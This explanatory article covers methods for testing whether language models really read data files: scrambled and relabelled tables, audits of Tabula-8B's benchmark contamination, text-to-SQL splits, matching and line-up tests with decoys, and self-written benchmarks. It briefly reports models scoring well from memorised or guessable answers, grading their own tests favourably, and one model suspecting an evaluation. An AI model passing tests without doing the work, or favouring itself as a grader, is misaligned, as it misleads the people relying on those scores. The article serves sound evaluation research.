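The bicycle test can use four files, one for each combination of original or coded headings and original or scrambled rentals. In the scrambled files, the count of 231 is beside hour 11. The tester checks whether the peak in the model's description moves from hour 8 to hour 11 in those files.

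| With original headings | With coded headings | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The peak moves | The peak moves | The model reads the counts and doesn't need the names |
| The peak stays at 8 | The peak moves | The model can read the counts, but the names override them |
| The peak moves | The description doesn't follow the counts | The model needs the names to make sense of the table |
| The peak stays at 8 | The description doesn't follow the counts | There is no sign that the model reads the counts |

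Testing with coded headings alone would give the same result for the first two models, although only the first would describe a user's file correctly. Testing with the original headings alone wouldn't distinguish the second model from the fourth, so the tester couldn't tell whether the model couldn't read the counts or its expectations had overridden them.

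## Does the ability carry over to tables with unfamiliar columns?

Most users want help with their own files, which may look nothing like the tables in a model's training data. Good results on familiar layouts don't show that a model can handle these files, so testers also use held-out schemas, which are column layouts kept out of training. But a table with a held-out schema can still be familiar in other ways.

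| What is new | Version of the bicycle table | What may still be familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | Next week's counts under the same headings | The names, the subject and the usual links between columns |
| Column names | The same six rows under "slot", "deg_c" and "hires" | The values, the links between them and the subject |
| Combination of columns | Hour and rentals beside the number of bicycles under repair | Each column by itself, and the subject |
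| Subject | Kiln shelf, clay moisture and cracked tiles | The task, such as finding the row with the highest count |

The second version would mislead a tester who looked only at the headings, because a model that had memorised the six rows could still recognise them.

### A model trained on millions of tables

Gardner, Perdomo and Schmidt (2024), in *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling*, tried to build a model that could make predictions on unseen tables. They collected about 4 million tables from web pages and GitHub into a dataset called T4, then trained Llama 3-8B, a small open language model, to predict one column of a table from the others. The resulting model, Tabula-8B, receives each row as short sentences, such as "The precipitation is 1.0", followed by a question and a list of possible answers. A prompt can also include solved examples from the same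 table.

Across 329 public datasets, Tabula-8B was 5 to 15 percentage points more accurate than XGBoost and TabPFN, two strong methods for tables, when all three received the same 1 to 32 solved examples.

Gorla and Puduppully (2026) re-examined the model on 165 of these datasets in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, giving it four solved examples each time. The datasets contain three kinds of task, which Puduppully (2026) illustrates with simple tables in *A Tale of Two Audits*. A binary task, such as predicting whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, has two possible answers. A categorical task, such as predicting a wine's quality score, has more than two. A quartile task requires the model to place a number, such as a house price, in the right one of four bands of equal size.

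### Lift over the commonest answer

On a dataset about strokes, Tabula-8B got 94.9% of the answers right. But 94.9% of the rows had the same answer, so a program that always gave that answer would have done equally well. Gorla and Puduppully therefore report lift:

lift = model's accuracy − accuracy of always giving the commonest answer

Lift was zero on the stroke dataset and −8.7 points on a dataset from Uber, where the model got 84.5% right and the simple program would have got 93.2%.

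| Task | Datasets | Median lift (points) | Mean lift (points) | Datasets with no positive lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quartile | 46 | 32.6 | 35.6 | 5 |
| Binary | 64 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 30 |
| Categorical | 55 | −0.3 | 10.9 | 30 |

(An appendix gives the median for quartile tasks as 32.9.)

So Tabula-8B failed to beat the simple program on 65 of the 165 datasets, and most of its good results came from quartile tasks. Part of the contrast comes from the measure. A model can gain up to 74 points if the most common answer covers 26% of the rows, but at most 30 if it covers 70%. Even so, a gain of 32.6 out of a possible 74 points is a much larger share than 2.5 out of 30.

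The simple program also has an advantage because it is given the most common answer in the whole test set, while the model gets only four examples. If 60% of rows have the same answer, that answer is the majority in only 48% of random samples of four. This also explains how Tabula-8B could beat XGBoost, which had only the same few examples, and still lose to the simple program.

Nor does zero lift mean that the model ignored the rows. Gorla and Puduppully also report Cohen's kappa,

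κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the model's accuracy and p_e is the accuracy expected by chance, given how often the model uses each answer and how often each is right. Always giving the same answer yields a kappa of zero. On a dataset of space missions, the model's lift was only 0.1 points but its kappa was 0.24, so its answers did carry some information about which missions differed from the rest.

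The 165 datasets are also not all independent tests. In each of ten binary datasets, the most common answer covers 65.1% of rows, and nearly all ten have "diabetes" in their names. They are probably copies of the Diabetes table that GPT-4 had memorised. Keeping only one of the ten would lower the median binary lift from 2.5 points to slightly below zero.

### Three kinds of leakage

Gorla and Puduppully searched T4 for the datasets on which Tabula-8B did best. They report three forms of contamination across eight of the top ten.

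The first is complete overlap. Tabula-8B was 99.6% accurate at predicting whether women in one dataset were in the labour force. All 753 rows of that dataset were in T4 with the answers, but with slightly different column names and answer labels. The columns "kids618" and "nwifeinc" in the test were "k618" and "inc" in T4, and the answers 1 and 0 were "yes" and "no".

The second is direct exposure of individual answers, often in several places. A Bitcoin dataset asks for the quartile of the day's closing price. The record for 27 May 2019, including the exact price, appeared in three parts of T4, and the one for 20 April 2021 appeared in four. But the model didn't need to have memorized them, because the question included an "adjusted" closing price that was identical to the closing price.

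The third is leakage of the task. In a dataset of Peloton exercise sessions, the task is to predict the day of the week, and the date is given. The team found no Peloton records in T4, but a search for one of the test dates, 30 November 2021, together with "Tuesday" returned 844 records, mostly from power-grid monitoring and bus schedules. The model could therefore already know the link between date and weekday even if the rows, columns and subject were new to it. Whether this should count as contamination is debatable, because people also use a calendar they already know. But a high score on this task is weak evidence that a model can find patterns in an unfamiliar table.

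Software that removes duplicates usually misses such cases. Gardner and colleagues removed identical tables by comparing a code calculated from each table's contents, but changing a single heading or cell changes that code. Comparing rows as text has the same weakness. A bicycle row with "temperature 13, rentals 231" doesn't match one with "temp_f 55.4, cnt 231", although both record the same hour. Comparing only the values would catch some copies, but it would also falsely match unrelated rows with common values. No comparison of rows would catch the Peloton case.

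Gardner and colleagues had checked for contamination by matching columns. They estimated that at most a third of their test tables might be in T4 and found no clear effect on the results. Tabula-8B's lead over XGBoost was even larger on the tables they considered clean. But if their check missed copies with changed names, some of those tables were contaminated too, which would hide an effect.

The critics' evidence also has a gap. Gorla and Puduppully write that the model saw every row of the labour dataset in training, but Tabula-8B trained on only about 8 billion of T4's 100 billion tokens. If the training sample was spread evenly, a record with one copy in T4 had roughly an 8% chance of being included, and one with four separate copies had roughly a 28% chance. The labour questions also state how many hours each woman worked. In both examples printed in the paper, that number reveals the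 answer, so memory is not the only possible explanation for the 99.6%.

### A control model with no training on tables

To find out how much the training on tables had helped, Gorla and Puduppully trained another copy of Llama 3-8B on Alpaca, which contains 50,000 general instructions and answers, such as tips for staying healthy, but no tables. They compared the models on the 119 binary and categorical datasets.

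| Model | Accuracy | Mean lift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-8B without further training | 47.7% | −9.4 |
| Always the commonest answer | About 57% | 0 |
| Llama 3-8B trained on Alpaca | 58.6% | +1.6 |
| Tabula-8B | 63.5% | +6.5 |

The paper's headline result is that the Alpaca model recovered 92.2% of Tabula-8B's performance, calculated as the ratio of their accuracies. This ratio has the same flaw as the mirage score: always giving the most common answer would recover about 90%. Measured by lift, the measure recommended in the paper, the Alpaca model recovered only 1.6 of Tabula-8B's 6.5 points, or about a quarter.

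The paper also attributes 69% of Tabula-8B's improvement over plain Llama to general instruction training. Much of that improvement probably came from learning to answer in the required format. On one weather dataset, plain Llama got 0.1% right, far worse than guessing, while the Alpaca model got 60.4%.

Both trained models started from the same Llama model, so the comparison is good evidence that much of Tabula-8B's accuracy doesn't depend on training with tables. It cannot show that either model fails to read them. The Alpaca model may have made good use of the rows in the prompt. Some of the datasets may also have been in Llama 3's training data, which Meta has not disclosed. Silvestri and colleagues found signs that another Llama model of this size had been exposed to the Adult table.

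The comparison also doesn't show that contamination explains the rest of Tabula-8B's lead. Removing five classification datasets, four with documented contamination and one that mostly tests text classification, only reduced its lead in mean lift from 4.9 to 4.1 points. Other leaks may have gone undetected, but the remaining lead could also be real.

On quartile tasks, the Alpaca model had a mean lift of 5.6 points, against 34.0 for Tabula-8B. The team suspected the model was just unfamiliar with the answer format, so they added 10,000 examples from 20 other quartile datasets. This raised its lift to 25.8, closing 71.3% of the gap. On 14 datasets unrelated to finance, it matched Tabula-8B, at 6.7 points against 6.5.

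However, these 10,000 examples were table rows, so they could have taught the model more than a format. They included share prices for the games company Roblox, which could have taught it to predict one price from another. They also included four datasets on insurance costs, and a fifth was in the test. The retrained model scored 83.4% on the fifth, compared with 65.9% for Tabula-8B and 32.4% for the original Alpaca model. That dataset may well contain the same records as the training data under another title, in which case the control was itself trained on test data.

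Gorla and Puduppully acknowledge that their search can show contamination but cannot rule it out, because they looked for particular patterns, mainly in the best-scoring datasets. They also acknowledge that they studied only one model, Tabula-8B, and about half of its test datasets. They chose Tabula-8B partly because its makers had released the training data, and they call the extension of their findings to other models a conjecture. In support of it, they note that none of five other papers on similar models reported a comparison with the most common answer.

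*What Really Matters for Table LLMs?* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found, across 16 benchmarks, that the choice of starting model mattered more than the table training data. But this doesn't mean that such training is useless or that the models rely on memory.

### New names and meaningless columns

Gardner and colleagues had already tested unfamiliar headings by replacing the column names with "X1", "X2" and so on while keeping the values. With 16 solved examples, the original names improved performance by only 3 to 5 percentage points, and with 32 they made practically no difference. The team suggests that the model relies more on the values as it receives more examples. This is some evidence that its ability carries over to renamed columns, although the rows could still have been familiar.

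Garnelo and Czarnecki went further and made the columns meaningless. They replaced the original columns with new ones, each a randomly weighted sum of the originals. Claude Opus 4.6 had to classify rows from these tables without running code. It did reasonably well with few columns, but with about 16 or more, it did no better on most datasets than always giving the most common answer. Eight ordinary classification methods stayed level or improved as columns were added.

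The result was the same on invented data. The team started with points described by two numbers and expanded them into as many as 64 columns without adding information. The ordinary methods still worked, but Opus 4.6 got steadily worse. When the team included the answer as one of 60 columns, the model copied it almost perfectly, so it could still find a single useful column.

The model could read a wide, unfamiliar table but couldn't combine its columns into a prediction. A tester who asked only for single values would overestimate how well the model's ability carries over. These results don't apply to assistants that run code, which could fit an ordinary statistical model instead. One author works for a company that makes a specialised model for tables, which the paper recommends.

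### Asking questions of an unfamiliar database

Text-to-SQL tasks provide a second test of unfamiliar columns. The model translates a question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. To find the busiest hour in the bicycle table, it has to write a query that selects "hour" from the row with the highest "rentals". The database program then reads the counts, so the task tests whether the model understands the schema more than whether it can read the values.

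To test a model on unfamiliar columns, researchers have to keep whole databases out of training, not just individual questions. Suppose a benchmark has ten questions about the bicycle database. If the model trains on eight of them and is tested on the other two, it can learn what each column means before the test. The training, development and test sets of Spider, a widely used benchmark, have no databases in common, according to *Agentic-SQL Revisited* (2026).

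This still doesn't make everything in the test new. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes Spider as having 10,181 questions about 200 databases from 138 subject areas, so some databases must share a subject. The split also controls only the training that researchers do with Spider itself. A modern language model may already have been trained on online copies of the test databases, questions and answers. *SPENCE* (2026) looks for signs of this by rewording questions and measuring how much accuracy falls, and predicts that Spider will be more exposed than BIRD, a newer benchmark.

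Scores fall sharply on harder benchmarks. *Jackal* (2025) lists results of about 91% on Spider, 73% on BIRD and 21% on Spider 2.0, which uses large company databases. These scores are too old to describe current models, and the paper warns against comparing them directly because the benchmarks use different scoring methods and set-ups. Audits have also found substantial errors in BIRD's answer key, according to *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?* (2026).

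Unfamiliar columns are only one possible reason for the low score on Spider 2.0. *BADGER* (2026) mentions schemas with more than 3,000 columns and several dialects of SQL. *Agentic Jackal* (2026) points to the need to run queries, correct errors and explore the database with tools. The same paper reports that wording alone caused a large drop on queries for Jira, a program for tracking work. Models scored over 90% when the question closely followed the query but under 30% when it was paraphrased. If a new database comes with differently worded questions, a tester could easily blame the columns for a drop caused by the wording.

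Private databases protect better against memorisation. BEAVER, a 2024 benchmark, uses real company databases and records of the queries people ran on them. *GROUND* (2026) reports that models with excellent scores on public benchmarks do poorly on it, so public scores are a poor guide to such work. But BEAVER's databases are also more intricate and its questions more analytical, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from unfamiliarity. To measure that, a tester would need familiar and unfamiliar databases of equal difficulty.

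### How new is a new schema?

When a company doesn't disclose its training data, nobody outside it can confirm that a schema is new to the model. Gorla and Puduppully suggest altering famous datasets, using data from after the training cutoff and asking the model to recite records, but they say these checks are only suggestive. Even a private file may have headings the model has seen. If a company's sales records come from a popular accounting program, thousands of public files may have the same headings.

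Testers can reduce this risk by inventing stranger schemas, but then a model may fail because the names are strange. They can check for this by putting the same values under different headings. For example, a tester could relabel the bicycle columns as kiln shelves, clay moisture in percent and cracked tiles, which would also fit the numbers, or as "florp", "zent" and "quib". In each version, the answer to "Which value in the first column goes with the highest value in the third?" is 8. A model that answers correctly for bicycles and tiles but not for "florp" has trouble with nonsense words, which few real files contain. If it answers correctly only for bicycles, it is more likely to have trouble with the user's own columns.

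## How can a free-text description be scored against chance?

A question such as "Which hour has the most rentals?" has one right answer, so the chance of guessing it is easy to work out. A free-text description has no obvious chance level. Suppose a model writes that bicycle rentals "vary considerably over the day, with clear high points and some quiet periods". A judge who checks this against the bicycle table will find no errors, but the description would fit nearly any other table of hourly rentals just as well.

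Psychologists call the human version of this problem the Barnum effect or the Forer effect. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) gave 39 students a personality questionnaire and a week later handed each of them a sketch with their name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, mostly from a newsstand astrology book, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself." On average, the students rated the sketch 4.26 out of 5 for how well it revealed their personality.

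The students also marked each statement as true, false or uncertain. Forer thought this was less misleading than an overall rating, but they still accepted 10.2 of the 13 statements on average. Most of the statements probably were true of them, but they were also true of their classmates, and no student had another sketch to compare.

### A matching test

A matching test supplies that comparison. The judge sees several files and has to work out which one the model described.

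1. Collect five files with the same headings, file name and number of rows, such as hourly bicycle rentals from five towns. Pick one at random.
2. Give the model only that file and ask for a description, in a new conversation.
3. Remove anything from the description that identifies the file without describing its contents, such as an upload number.
4. Show the description and all five files, in random order, to a judge who doesn't know which file the model received. The judge has to pick one, even when unsure.
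5. Repeat with new sets of files until the planned number is complete. Report the share of correct picks, with the names of the model and the judge and the date.

No one who knows the answer should have contact with the judge, so it is best to have a program do the shuffling and record the picks.

The random draw in the first step is what fixes the chance level. Let T be the position of the true file among m files and J the judge's pick. If the description does not depend on which of the files the model received, then J and T are independent, and

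P(J = T) = Σⱼ P(J = j) × 1/m = 1/m

With five files, chance accuracy is 20%, however the judge chooses. A judge who always picks the first file, or always picks the one with the most dramatic peaks, will still be right 20% of the time.

Greenberg and Ferretti (2024), in *Can astrologers truly gain insights about people from entire astrological charts?*, ran a test of this kind with astrologers. They showed them 50 pieces of information about a person and asked which of five birth charts was that person's. The other four charts came from random dates, times and places. Guessing would get 2.4 of the 12 questions right on average, and the 152 astrologers averaged 2.49. A judge's confidence is a poor substitute for the score. The five astrologers who called themselves world-class experts thought afterwards that they had averaged 10.2 correct answers, but they had averaged 2.2.

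### Choosing the decoys

The decoys determine what a correct pick can show.

| Decoys | What can give the right file away | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Files about other subjects, with other headings | The subject and column names | Nothing about the values |
| Same headings, values from other towns | A single count, or the range of counts | The description contains some of the values |
| Same headings and the same values in each column, arranged differently | Which values share a row | The description reflects the joint structure |

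The decoys should have the same column names as the real file. If they were about hospital admissions and house prices, the judge could find the bicycle file from the word "rentals", and a model that had read only the headings would get a perfect score. If the judge succeeds with unrelated decoys but drops to 20%, the chance rate, when all five files have the same headings, the descriptions probably contain only what the schema suggests. The test with unrelated decoys is still worth running because it shows that the judge understands the task.

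Even with matching headings, a tester can get a false success by always giving the model the real file and using scrambled copies as decoys. In the scrambled bicycle table, rentals peak at hour 11 and almost nobody cycles at 8. A model that never opened the file would write about commuters, and the judge would correctly pick the only file with commuting peaks. Drawing the model's file at random from the whole set prevents this. If the model gets a scrambled file, the same description leads the judge to pick the real file, which is now the wrong answer.

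A better set contains only plausible files. For example, swapping the counts at hours 8 and 17 makes the evening peak higher than the morning peak, and nobody could tell from the headings which version the model received. With two files, the chance level is 50%.

A single copied number can also be enough for a correct pick. If only one town has a count of 231, a description that mentions 231 identifies that town, even if the model read no other row. Decoys with the same values in a different arrangement make this harder. A tester who cares about trends can ask for a description without numbers.

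### The line-up protocol

Statisticians use a similar test to check whether a pattern in a plot is real. In *Statistical inference for exploratory data analysis and model diagnostics*, Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009) named it the line-up, after the police procedure in which a witness tries to pick a suspect out of a row of people. A program makes 19 null plots, which show data with no real pattern, and hides the plot of the real data among them. A viewer then picks the plot that looks most different. If the real data also had no pattern, the viewer would pick the real plot with probability 1/20, so a correct pick has a p-value of 0.05.

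To test whether two variables are related, Buja and colleagues make the null plots by shuffling one variable, as in the scrambled bicycle table. Wickham, Cook and colleagues recommend the line-up in *Graphical inference for infovis* (2010) as a guard against apophenia, the tendency to see patterns in noise.

A line-up asks whether the data contain a visible pattern, while a matching test asks whether a description contains information about the data. But a line-up can go wrong in some of the same ways:

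- **The viewer may know the data.** Buja and colleagues require viewers who have not seen the real plot, because they might recognise it even if it had no pattern. A model judge starts each conversation without memory of the last one, but it may remember a famous dataset from training.
- **The null plots may differ in the wrong way.** One of the paper's examples hides a histogram of restaurant tips among samples from a normal distribution. The real tips are skewed, but they also pile up at whole and half dollars, so a viewer could pick the right plot without noticing the skew.
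- **There may be too few data.** In another example, the real daily returns of the bank HSBC are hidden among seven shuffled versions. The authors expect viewers to have trouble finding them in the 259 trading days of 2005, which was a calm year. Over 2,087 days from 1998 to 2005, bursts of volatility make them stand out.

When several viewers look at the same line-up, Buja and colleagues combine their picks with the binomial distribution. If two of five viewers pick the real plot out of 20, the p-value is about 0.02. (The paper gives the probability of k or fewer correct picks, which must be an error for k or more.) This calculation assumes the viewers are independent, which is doubtful when they all see the same plots, because one plot may stand out to everyone by chance. If all five viewers always agreed, the chance of five correct picks would be 1 in 20, not the 1 in 3.2 million that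 independence implies. For the same reason, ten runs of a model judge on one description count as a single result.

*Utilizing Distance Metrics on Lineups to Examine What People Read* (2014) points out that people can look through only so many plots. A computer doesn't have this limit. In *Automated residual plot assessment with the R package autovi*, Li, Cook and colleagues (2026) use a small vision model, not a language model, to score plots of residuals, the errors left over after fitting a statistical model. It scores each plot separately for how strongly it departs from what a correct model would leave. *Automated Assessment of Residual Plots with Computer Vision Models* (2024) explains that such a network can give a plot without a pattern a score above zero. The score therefore means little without null plots to compare it with.

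By default, the software compares the real plot with 100 null plots. In one example, a straight line predicts cars' stopping distances from their speeds, and the residual plot gets a p-value of 0.0396. That equals 4/101, which suggests that three null plots scored at least as high as the real one and that the software includes the real plot in both counts.

The same method would work for descriptions. A judge can rate how well a description fits each file separately, without comparing files. If b of N decoys fit at least as well as the true file, the p-value is

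(1 + b) / (1 + N)

If there are 19 decoys and none fits the description as well as the true file does, this gives a p-value of 0.05, as in the line-up. The true file again has to be a random draw from the set.

### How many correct picks are enough?

A single correct pick out of five files proves little, so the test has to cover many files. With 20 descriptions and five options each, the expected number of correct picks by chance is four. The probability of at least k correct is

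P(X ≥ k) = Σᵢ₌ₖ²⁰ C(20, i) × 0.2ⁱ × 0.8²⁰⁻ⁱ

where C(20, i) is the number of ways to choose which i picks are correct. This is 0.087 for seven, 0.032 for eight and 0.010 for nine. A tester who accepts a 5% risk of a false success would therefore require eight, and should choose that threshold before seeing any results. The calculation assumes that the 20 files are independent, which is often untrue of files made by one person.

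The threshold limits how often a model passes by chance, but a model with a real ability can still fail the test. The table shows how often a model would pass at different true hit rates, where the true hit rate is the share of correct picks it would make over a very large number of files.

| True hit rate | Reaches 8 of 20 | Reaches 9 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (chance) | 3% | 1% |
| 30% | 23% | 11% |
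| 40% | 58% | 40% |
| 50% | 87% | 75% |
| 60% | 98% | 94% |

A model with a hit rate of 40%, twice the chance level, would get fewer than eight of the 20 picks right, and so fail the test, 42% of the time. Failing is therefore weak evidence that the model can't read the files. A pass gives only a rough estimate of how well the model reads them. Nine correct picks out of 20 is 45%, but the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 23% to 68%.

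Using more files helps. With 40 files, the threshold rises to 13 correct, and a model with a 40% hit rate reaches it 87% of the time.

Adding decoys can help as much as adding files. Suppose the descriptions identify the file with certainty in 25% of cases and give no clue in the rest. With five options, the hit rate is 25% plus a fifth of the remaining 75%, or 40%. With 20 options, the hit rate falls to about 29%, but chance falls to 5%, so four correct picks out of 20 are enough. The model would reach that threshold 87% of the time, the same as with twice as many files. However, the judge has to read 20 tables for every description and may become less accurate.

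The threshold has to be stricter when a tester tries many models or prompts, as with searches for differences between groups. If 20 models guess at random, the chance that at least one gets eight or more correct is 48%.

### No false claims in 20 files

With null inputs, the tester instead counts false claims and hopes for none. Buja and colleagues also have a protocol for this, called the Rorschach after the inkblot test. An analyst looks at a series of null plots, and their rate of false discovery is the share in which they report a pattern. The analyst should not know that all the plots are null, so the administrator may mix in the real one. This precaution also matters for language models, because Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that Frailey's copied groups might be a test.

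A perfect result on a small number of files is weaker than it sounds. If a model makes a false claim on a share q of null files, the probability of seeing none in n independent files is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model makes no false claims about 20 null files, the upper limit on its false-claim rate, q, is 13.9%. A model that invents a difference in about one null file out of seven could therefore still get through all 20 without a false claim. One false claim in 20 raises the upper limit to about 22%.

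| Null files without a false claim | Highest rate still compatible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

### Matching or counting true statements?

A tester can split a description into statements and check each one, instead of matching the whole description to a file. This finds errors that matching misses. For example, if a model writes that rentals reached 231 at hour 8, "the coldest hour of the day", the judge will probably still pick the right file, even though hour 6 was colder.

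But a count of true statements has the same weakness as Forer's questionnaire. Checking the statements against a decoy as well partly fixes this. Here the decoy is the bicycle table with the counts at hours 8 and 17 swapped.

| Statement | True file | Decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Rentals are lowest early in the morning and late in the evening | True | True |
| Rentals peak at commuting hours | True | True |
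| The three warmest hours have more rentals than the three coolest | True | True |
| The morning peak is higher than the evening peak | True | False |

All four statements are true of the right file, and three are also true of the decoy. Subtracting the decoy's 75% from the right file's 100% leaves 25 percentage points, all from the last statement. A description with only the first three statements would score 100% for accuracy but zero after the subtraction. Over many randomly drawn files, a model that ignores the values should average about zero on this measure, however well it guesses.

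A description can also score high on accuracy by saying little. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026), which studies captions for time series (values recorded over time), notes that a caption with only a few correct numerical claims can score high on precision, the share of claims that are correct. The paper therefore also reports recall, which falls when a caption leaves things out. Its own model had the highest recall, at 0.186, and the outside models ranged from 0.018 to 0.141.

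In *CaTS-Bench*, Zhou, Yashwante and colleagues (2025) checked whether captions gave the correct minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of a series, within 5%. QwenVL, an open model, stated a minimum in 61 of 120 captions about population data and was right every time. For crime data, it stated a minimum in 150 of 153 captions and was right in 27. Precision, the share of stated minimums that were correct, was therefore 100% for population and 18% for crime, but 49% of the population captions gave no minimum. The paper defines its success rate as a share of attempts, but its printed rates match these counts only if they are shares of all captions.

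The 5% tolerance can also hide a lack of detail. It would accept any whole number from 220 to 242 as the highest count in the bicycle table. If the decoy towns have maximums of 225 and 238, a claim that passes this check doesn't distinguish them.

Counting claims also requires a reliable way to extract them and a complete answer key. Zhou and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to extract the claims, then repeated the extraction with two other models. The resulting rankings of the captioning models mostly agreed, with rank correlations between 0.75 and 0.99.

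The answer key may have been a bigger problem, because it probably lacked the correct standard deviations for three of the eight subject areas. All four models in a detailed breakdown scored exactly zero on standard deviations in those areas. The number of results recorded as missing there also equals the total number of captions, even though every model had stated a value in at least 72% of them. The team sees the zeros as a fundamental gap in the models' abilities, but one of the four calculated its answers with code and got 96% of the standard deviations right on the crime data.

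A matching test doesn't need an answer key for individual claims, and it can use remarks that are hard to check individually, such as "the evening decline is gradual". However, each description yields only a single right or wrong pick. A tester can run both a matching test and a claim-by-claim check on the same descriptions. If the judge picks the right file but many statements are false, the model has read something and reported it inaccurately. If nearly every statement is true but the judge picks the right file no more often than chance, the description is too general.

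### When the judge is a model

Matching hundreds of descriptions by hand is slow, so testers will often use a language model as the judge. One task in *CaTS-Bench* measures how well models do this by having them read a caption and pick the series it describes from among decoys. Zhou and colleagues made the decoys by shuffling the values, reversing their order or adding noise. GPT-4o was right 77% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash 61%, compared with 83% for university students working without tools.

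These models are old, and the team kept only questions that another model, Qwen 2.5 Omni, had answered wrongly, so the rates would probably be higher on ordinary cases. Still, they show that a low matching score can result from the judge's errors. If the judge is right 77% of the time, even a model that always wrote an adequate description would score only about 77%.

The format of the options also matters. When they were line plots, the best model was right 34% of the time and the students 95%. A model judge may therefore do better with the numbers than with plots, and better still if it can run code to check a claim against each file.

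The same doubt applies to tests of people. According to Discover Magazine's *Are personality tests any more accurate than astrology?*, participants in Shawn Carlson's 1985 test of astrology could not pick out their own personality scores. If people can't recognise their own personality profile, their failure to recognise their horoscope is little evidence that it is wrong. In a later study, 80% recognised their personality scores, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

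A tester can measure the judge's ability by giving it descriptions that are certain to contain enough information to identify the right file. For the bicycle files, a program could use each file's own values to write a sentence such as "The busiest hour is 8, with 231 rentals, and the quietest is 6, with 38." If the judge picks the right file for only 60% of these, a score of 45% for the model's descriptions looks much better than it would if the judge had picked correctly every time.

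The judge should also take the test without a description. If it still finds the true file more than 20% of the time, something other than the description is revealing the answer. With decoys like those in *CaTS-Bench*, a judge might notice that the shuffled and noisy series look too jagged to be real. A judge might also recognise the one unaltered copy of a public dataset. Drawing the true file at random from the whole set should bring this score back to 20%, so a higher score would point to a mistake in the procedure, such as a file name the tester forgot to remove.

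If the draw is properly random, a judge's biases mostly hide a model's real ability. For example, suppose a judge ignored the description half the time and picked the first file. Those picks would be right only 20% of the time, so the model's hit rate would drop from 60% to 40%, and its chance of reaching eight correct picks out of 20 would fall from 98% to 58%.

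## Can a test built from one's own files be trusted?

Testers often write their own files because a model may have memorised the public ones, and because real data rarely come with a known right answer. Someone who invents a bicycle table knows that no model has trained on it, and can set the evening peak higher than the morning peak. But the tester also chooses the subject, layout, patterns and number of files. Any of these choices can let a model pass without reading the data, or make it fail for a reason that wouldn't arise with a real file.

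### Files that look the way everyone expects

Someone who invents a file of bicycle rentals will probably give it the commuting peaks that a model would already predict from the headings. *Can Deep Neural Networks Predict Data Correlations from Column Names?* (2021) uses language models to predict which columns of a table are correlated from their names alone, much as most people would guess that a car's maker and model are correlated.

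Suppose a tester writes 20 bicycle files and makes the morning peak higher in 16 of them because that seems normal. A model that always says the morning peak is higher will score 80% without opening a file. If the tester tosses a coin for each file to decide which peak is higher, the same model will score about 50%.

Published tests have this weakness too. In *DSGym*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents data-analysis questions from three benchmarks but withheld the data files. Accuracy fell by 86.8% on DAEval, but by only 44.4% on DiscoveryBench and 40.5% on QRData. Some of QRData's questions are multiple-choice, so lucky guesses explain part of the remaining accuracy, and memorization may explain more. Still, the results are direct evidence that models can answer many questions about data files without seeing them, as Asadi and colleagues found with images.

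### Files written by a language model

A tester can save time by asking a language model to invent the files, but another model may then guess what is in them. The best-known evidence comes from Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Imagination*. They asked 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3 families to write multiple-choice questions about concepts that don't exist and mark one of the four options as correct. One question was which two particles are involved in the fictional "Peterson interaction".

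Each model wrote 40 questions in each of 17 subjects, 20 directly and 20 after inventing a paragraph about the concept, for a total of 8,840 across all models. The models then answered one another's questions in new conversations, without seeing the paragraphs. The team also tried to guess the answers to 340 of the questions, and a later version of the paper, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025), gives their scores.

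| Who answered | Questions written directly | Questions based on an invented paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% |
| The researchers | 35% | 55% |
| The 13 models, on average | 54% | 86% |

Each model's score leaves out the questions that model refused to answer. This matters most for Claude 3 Opus, which answered only 44% of the directly written questions.

Models did best on questions that they or a model from the same family had written, but they also beat chance on every other model's questions. So using a different company's model to write the files doesn't solve the problem.

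Some of the answers could be guessed from the wording. For most of the models that wrote the questions, the correct option was the longest of the four in more than half of the questions based on a paragraph. When the researchers guessed, they beat chance by about half as much as the models did on these questions, and by about a third as much on the others. Zhou and colleagues found no simple rule that explained the rest of the models' advantage. Always choosing the option whose text was most probable under a model worked only about as well as human guessing.

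The effect may not depend on the multiple-choice format, because the 2025 version reports similar results when models wrote answers without seeing any options. But the study used models from 2023 and 2024 and did not test data files. If a tester asks one model for a bicycle file with a surprising feature, nobody knows how often another model would guess the surprise. The tester can easily check this by giving the second model only the headings and asking what the surprise might be.

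A model may also do unusually well on a test that it wrote itself. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts for a translation test, translate all the texts, and grade the translations. On average, each model ranked itself first on its own test. Much of this advantage came from the grading. A model's advantage on its own texts was 0.26 to 0.55 places in the ranking of three when it also graded, and 0.09 to 0.24 places when an independent program graded.

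Although the prompt asked for varied topics, lengths and styles, a model's texts on different topics resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts. Most of the texts were in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, which the models write poorly. Xu and colleagues say that such patterns are minimal in widely used languages, so a spreadsheet with English headings may show less of this effect.

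In *Silencer* (2025), Yuan, Li and colleagues studied why models have an advantage on tests they wrote themselves, using mathematics and language tests written by seven models. They attribute 67% of the advantage in mathematics and 80% in language to wrong answer keys. A model that makes a mistake when writing the key tends to make the same mistake when taking the test, and so gets credit for it. They attribute the rest to the choice of questions and the writing style.

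For data files, a tester can avoid most wrong answer keys by calculating the answers with a program. The program should use the finished file rather than the instructions for making it, because a model told to write a file with a higher evening peak may fail to do so.

### Patterns left by a template

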